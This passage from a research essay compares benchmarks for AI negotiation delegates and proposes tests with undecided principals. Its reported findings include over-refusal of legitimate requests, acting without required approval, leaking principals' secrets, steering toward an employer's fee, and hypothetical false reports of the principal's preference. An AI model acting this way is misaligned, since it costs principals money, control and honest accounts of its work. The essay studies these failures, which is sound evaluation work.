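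The totals can mislead when time passes between the trades. If she worked under B for a year before the delegate accepted A⁻, she spent two more days a week at home that year, which may have been worth the money. Her range may also have changed. A newcomer who valued a day at 6,500 last spring and values it at 4,500 now has changed her mind for a good reason, and her delegate should use the new value. The evaluator also can't add up trades made for different people, since one principal's extra day at home doesn't make up for another's lost salary.

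Records from many principals can still help evaluate the charge that the delegate was serving the employer. A single signature on A can't settle this, because A was permissible anyway. If the delegate has settled 40 open pairs of this kind and chosen the office job in 38, chance is not a plausible explanation, but a fixed habit of taking the higher salary would produce the same record. In a simulation, the evaluator can run the same negotiations twice, with the employer's fee attached first to the office job and then to the job with more days at home. A delegate with a fixed habit will sign the same deals both times. If its choices change with the fee, the evaluator has grounds for the charge, even if every deal was undominated.

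## What current tests of AI delegates count as a gap

In a simulated job negotiation, the designer decides both what the principal wants and what the employer will pay. Designers of recent tests of AI delegates have mostly given the principal a fixed limit or a complete ranking. The delegate may not know all the principal's preferences, but such a test contains an answer to any question about them.

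### Limits and permissions

Each simulated principal in Liu's test, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, gives the delegate two thresholds. The delegate may accept an offer at or above the higher one on its own, must never accept one below the lower one, and has to ask about anything in between. For example, a principal who wants a refund might let the delegate accept $170 or more and rule out anything under $145. If the company offers $150, the delegate has to ask, and the principal will say yes because the offer is above her lower threshold. In 30% of situations, the principal tightens that threshold on the third turn, so she could then refuse the same offer.

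Liu counts an episode as a faithful success if the delegate reaches the right outcome without breaching loyalty, authority or confidentiality. Across 17 open-weight models, the success rate ranged from 6% to 75%. A rule-based agent, written with some knowledge of how Liu generates the scenarios, reached 92%. The models acted without required approval in 2% to 23% of episodes. Of the agreements they made after the principal had tightened her limit, 13% met the old limit but not the new one.

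The band between the thresholds is a gap in the delegate's authority, not in her preferences, because Liu measures every deal on a single scale. The delegate knows that $150 is better for her than $145 and only needs her permission to accept it.

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) introduces PrincipalBench, which also sets the principal's limits in advance. The delegate receives a briefing with her private facts, her limits and the positions she has taken, and then talks to someone who wants to exploit them. Li and Shi score whether the delegate leaks a secret, gives way under pressure or refuses a reasonable request from the principal herself. Nine of 13 models failed in at most 19.5% of cases. Three failed in at least 53.6%, almost always by refusing legitimate requests.

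In one of Li and Shi's examples, a woman selling her car says she would accept at least $12,000 and walk away below $11,500. An evaluator might ask whether she would accept $11,700. Li and Shi mark a delegate that accepts $11,500 as breaching her limit, so they apparently treat $12,000 as the limit and don't consider her preference unsettled between the two figures. According to Liu's comparison of the two tests, PrincipalBench provides no way to ask for her consent.

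### A value for every option

Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* tells the delegate even more. When the delegate schedules a meeting, it starts with a number between 0 and 1 for how much the user values each time slot. When it buys a product, it knows the highest price she would pay. The main score, outcome optimality, is 1 for the best outcome the user could have had from the negotiation and 0 for the worst. A second score, due diligence, measures how often the delegate's steps match those of a sensible fixed procedure. Four models completed nearly every task, but all of them had outcome scores at or near zero when buying.

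The delegate doesn't need to ask the user about her preferences because it already has all of them. Microsoft suggests that she could supply the numbers herself or that software could infer them from her calendar. Either method would give every slot a number, including those she can't rank.

Suppose she can't weigh quiet mornings against the school run, and two value functions are permissible for her.

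| Slot | Value under the first function | Value under the second | Outcome optimality under each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 and 0.17 |
| 14:00 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.17 and 1 |
| 16:00 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 and 0 |

Averaging the two scores gives 0.58 for both 9:00 and 14:00, which treats an unsettled choice between them as a tie. A delegate that books 16:00 makes a mistake under either function. Microsoft acknowledges a related limit, that a single score may not suit tasks such as drafting sensitive messages.

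Developers also train delegates on fixed values like these. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) uses six negotiation games in which the principal has a price limit, weighted terms or ranked time slots. Before training on calendars, one small model scheduled a meeting in 92% of games, but only 16% of games ended with a slot the user liked best, and 63% were worth nothing to the user. Rewarding better slots is a sensible remedy, but a model trained only for users who always have a favourite gets no practice with users who don't.

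An answer key with one correct option is stricter still. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether misleading claims can change a delegate's decision. Each case has one gold-standard option, based on the user's constraints, her preferences and the reliable evidence, and every other option counts as wrong. If the principal with the job had no preference between A and B, only one of them would still be correct under the key, and a delegate that signed the other would fail.

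### Acting when every ranking agrees

A delegate doesn't have to close every gap. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, give a rule for deciding when a gap matters. Let *P* be the preferences the user has stated, Comp(*P*) the set of complete rankings that fit them, and Γ(*p*) the set of actions that are acceptable under the ranking *p*. With the objective and the constraints fixed, the shared actions are

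R = ⋂ Γ(*p*), taken over every *p* in Comp(*P*).

If R contains any actions, the agent should take one without asking. If R is empty but each ranking has an acceptable action, the agent should ask about the missing preference. If no action satisfies the constraints, the agent should propose the smallest permitted change to them, which Li and colleagues call relaxing.

For the principal with the job, if the only offers are B (90, 3) and C (88, 3), R contains B, so the delegate can sign B. If the offers are A (100, 1) and B, which form an open pair, R is empty and the delegate has to ask.

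Li and colleagues tested the rule on four kinds of problem: allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing an apartment and matching two groups of people. In the tasks about preferences, they hid one comparison, which left two possible rankings. They paired each task with one that required the opposite decision, so that an agent could not do well by always asking or always acting. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 92.57% of 4,320 tasks. Of its 321 errors, 303 came in tasks where it already had enough information to act. Those made up half of all tasks, so its error rate was about 14% on them and below 1% on the rest. Claude 5 Sonnet showed the same pattern, with 468 of its 551 errors in tasks that called for action. These totals include tasks with unclear objectives or impossible constraints, which make up two-thirds of the set.

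The tendency to intervene too often depends partly on the instructions. In a separate set of paired tasks, Astra made both decisions correctly in 76.67% of pairs under the original instructions and in 98.33% when the instructions specified the form of the answer.

The rule treats every gap as one that an answer would fill. Suppose the delegate asks about A and B, and the principal says after careful thought that she can't rank them. Her reply doesn't rule out any complete ranking, so Comp(*P*) still includes rankings with A first and rankings with B first, and R is still empty. Under the rule, the delegate has to keep asking for as long as she gives the same reply. Relaxing a constraint wouldn't help, since both deals are feasible.

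This never came up in the experiments. In a follow-up with 540 tasks that required a question or a relaxed constraint, every valid first response received feedback that let the model finish. Astra completed 99.07% of those tasks.

A small change to the rule would cover the undecided principal. We can replace the complete rankings with the candidates of the two-level set, each of which may contain one utility function or many. Let Γ(*U*) be the deals that are not at fault under the candidate *U*. The shared deals are then

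R* = ⋂ Γ(*U*), taken over every remaining candidate *U*.

Before the delegate asks, the candidates include single weights below 5, under which B is at fault, and single weights above 5, under which A is at fault. R* is therefore empty, and the delegate should ask. If her reply is good enough evidence to rule out a hidden exact weight, every remaining candidate has weights on both sides of 5. Neither deal is at fault under any of these candidates, so R* contains both A and B, and the delegate may sign either unless she has reserved the choice for herself. Unlike the original rule, the changed rule treats "I can't say" as an answer.

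### Preferences that come up along the way

*ACCORD* (2026) allows more variety than the other tests. It has 100 shopping scenarios and 100 travel scenarios, and in each a language model plays a user with a written list of preferences. The user doesn't mention some of them until the agent asks, and she is flexible about others. For example, one user wants a protein powder without genetically modified ingredients, but her satisfaction would still be 4 out of 10 if the powder had them. Where the shop can't meet a preference, she has a second choice, such as vanilla instead of strawberry. She forms some other preferences only when the agent mentions the relevant feature. One runner, for instance, has never heard of carbon-fibre plates until she sees a shoe with one.

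The agent's score is the average satisfaction over the whole list, provided the purchase or booking meets the user's basic goal. This average decides every trade-off. The protein powder scenario has six preferences, so a powder that falls short only on genetic modification scores (5 + 0.4)/6, or 0.90, and one that contains gluten but is otherwise right scores 5/6, or 0.83. A flexible preference in *ACCORD* has a known exchange rate, as if the principal had told us that an extra day at home is worth exactly 4,000. Two products with the same average are treated as tied.

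The preferences that form during the conversation are also scripted in advance. The scenarios are built around a product or booking that satisfies the user, so, as in CoPref, the agent can help her discover her preferences but can't change them. Even so, the best of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied every preference in fewer than 30% of scenarios, and prompting the models to think about their uncertainty before each step didn't improve the results.

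### Asking, assuming and failing to notice

Other researchers remove details from complete tasks. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) deletes one or two details from long office, coding and tool-use tasks, producing 285 incomplete versions. In one group of tasks with two details missing, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in at least one of three attempts on 38.7% of tasks, and on 80.6% when it could ask a simulated user questions. GPT-5.2 asked too many questions, while Google's Gemini models asked too few.

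In Pu and colleagues' test, the simulated user always answers questions about the deleted details and tells the agent to use its best judgment about everything else. No other user in these tests comes closer to being undecided. A principal who couldn't rank A and B might also tell her delegate to use its best judgment, but she would have no ranking to give even if the delegate asked the right question. The simulated user gives that reply only when the question is irrelevant.

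Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* that when a question lacked details, research agents, which search the literature and write reports, filled them in with assumptions from their training. The agents often went ahead without asking the user, even when they had noticed that something was missing.

Wen and colleagues chose which kinds of detail to remove by studying three junior researchers who had revised their questions after reading an agent's first answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the revision added information. Wen and colleagues classify this information as omitted from the first question, but a researcher may have formed some of her preferences while reading the answer. Scoring the first report against the complete question assumes that she had them all along.

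*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pairs each task that an agent should carry out with a version in which it should refuse or ask, for instance because the instruction is ambiguous. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs, averaged over eight types of problem. The test ends the task as soon as the agent asks, so its designers never had to decide what the user would have replied. The same task could therefore represent an unelicited gap (the user has a preference but wasn't asked) or an indeterminate one (the user has no settled preference).

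*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) gives the agent an incomplete request in half the tasks. Asking a question counts as correct in those tasks and incorrect in the others. The agent estimates how incomplete the request is, from 0 to 1, and asks once its estimate reaches a threshold. If the principal replies that she can't choose, her request is as incomplete as before, so the agent will ask again unless it lowers its estimate anyway.

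### A user with no fixed preference

An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, do consider users who have no fixed preference between two actions. They write about home assistants that act without being told, for example by closing the blinds. They point out that asking such a user repeatedly or collecting more data may not make her choices more predictable. They suggest that the assistant could stop looking for a single favourite, alternate between acceptable actions, choose the action that is easiest to undo, or ask only when the consequences are substantial. They did not test any of these proposals.

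They discuss users with no fixed preference alongside users who find several options equally acceptable and users who decide for reasons the assistant can't observe. For a delegate, these are different cases. Slightly improving one option can distinguish an indifferent principal from an undecided one. Someone who opens the blinds on some days and closes them on others may know exactly what she wants each day. Alternating is riskier with contracts than with blinds, since a delegate that switches between options its principal hasn't ranked can lose the principal money.

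None of the tests above includes a principal who considers a relevant question and still can't rank the options. *ACCORD*'s comparison with six earlier tests has no category for this case either.

| Test | What the delegate doesn't know about the principal | What it gets by asking | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, SovereignNegotiation-Bench | What she will approve if she changes her limit | Approval or refusal | Authority only |
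| Li and Shi, PrincipalBench | Nothing about her limits | No channel for consent | None |
| Microsoft, SocialReasoning-Bench | Nothing about her values | It has no need to ask | None |
| Li and colleagues, tasks about preferences | One comparison | The missing comparison, in the follow-up | Unelicited |
| *ACCORD* | Withheld or scripted later preferences | The preference, sometimes only after an example | Unelicited |
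| Pu and colleagues | One or two deleted details | The deleted detail | Unelicited |
| Liu and colleagues, ambiguous tasks | What she meant | No reply, because the task ends | Could be either |

So a delegate could do well on all of these tests and still pester an undecided principal until the offers expired, or invent a preference on her behalf.

### Simulating an undecided principal

Such a principal would not be hard to add. Her preferences could be the weights from 4 to 7. When the delegate asks about two deals, the program works out which is better at a weight of 4 and at a weight of 7. With the simple formula for pay and days at home, those two checks are enough. If the same deal wins both times, she prefers it. If each wins once, she replies that she can't say. A language model can phrase the reply, but it shouldn't decide the content, because it might invent a preference to be helpful.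 Liu already uses fixed rules to decide the principal's answers.

To count as having an unsettled preference between jobs A and B, a person should still say she prefers neither when the question is reworded and when the salary in A is raised by 1,000. If the raise makes her choose A, she may only have been indifferent. The answer key also shouldn't list either job as the one she really prefers.

The delegate shouldn't be able to recognize the principal from the briefing, so the evaluator can use the same briefing for several principals, saying only that the principal's weight is between 2 and 10. Each negotiation has two versions. In the first, the employer offers A, B and C. In the second, A⁺ (101, 1) replaces A.

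| Simulated principal | Reply about A and B | Deals at fault among A, B and C | Deals at fault among A⁺, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 4.5 | Prefers A | B, C | B, C |
| Weight of 5 | Equally good | C | B, C |
| Weight of 6 | Prefers B | A, C | A⁺, C |
| Weight of 6, but needs to know the train fare first | Can't say yet | A, C | A⁺, C |
| All weights from 4 to 7 | Can't say | C | C |

A delegate that always signs B fails with the first principal, and one that always takes the one-day job fails with the third. To pass with all five, a delegate has to ask and then use the reply. *AgentAbstain* works the same way, since an agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right.

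The fourth principal prevents a different shortcut, in which a delegate passes by giving up at the first "I can't say". The delegate has to find out whether she needs a fact, and tell her the fare if she does. Once the fifth principal has said that she needs nothing more, the delegate should stop asking which deal is better. If both offers expire after ten turns, a delegate that keeps asking will leave her with neither.

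The evaluator should score the conversation separately from the deal. Signing either A or B is acceptable for the fifth principal, but the delegate would be making a false statement if it told her afterwards that it chose "the one you preferred." In another version, the briefing could reserve any close choice for her, so the delegate would have to ask her which deal to sign.

A test in which the principal's replies never change can't show whether a delegate pushes people towards convenient answers. The evaluator could add a principal who agrees to A when the delegate asks a leading question, and score the deal using the range she had before the question. The evaluator could also continue the negotiation after the first agreement to see whether the delegate accepts the losing series of swaps from A to B to A⁻ (99, 1).

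Existing tests need only modest changes to cover unsettled preferences. Li and colleagues already hide a single comparison. They could let the user reply that neither option ranks above the other, and then score the delegate as correct if it acts. Liu's delegates would have to negotiate over at least two terms, because with only one the principal would have nothing to be undecided about.

A simulation can show how a delegate treats a principal who really is undecided, but not whether the delegate can recognize an undecided person among real people. Researchers could make the simulated principals' replies more realistic by taking volunteers through the questioning protocol and basing the simulated principals on the volunteers' answers and wording.

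A delegate trained on the test could learn to stop asking too early if most of the principals who said "I can't say" were truly undecided, or to keep asking if hardly any were. Since the laboratory experiments don't show how many such gaps would last, the evaluator should report a separate result for each type of principal instead of one average.
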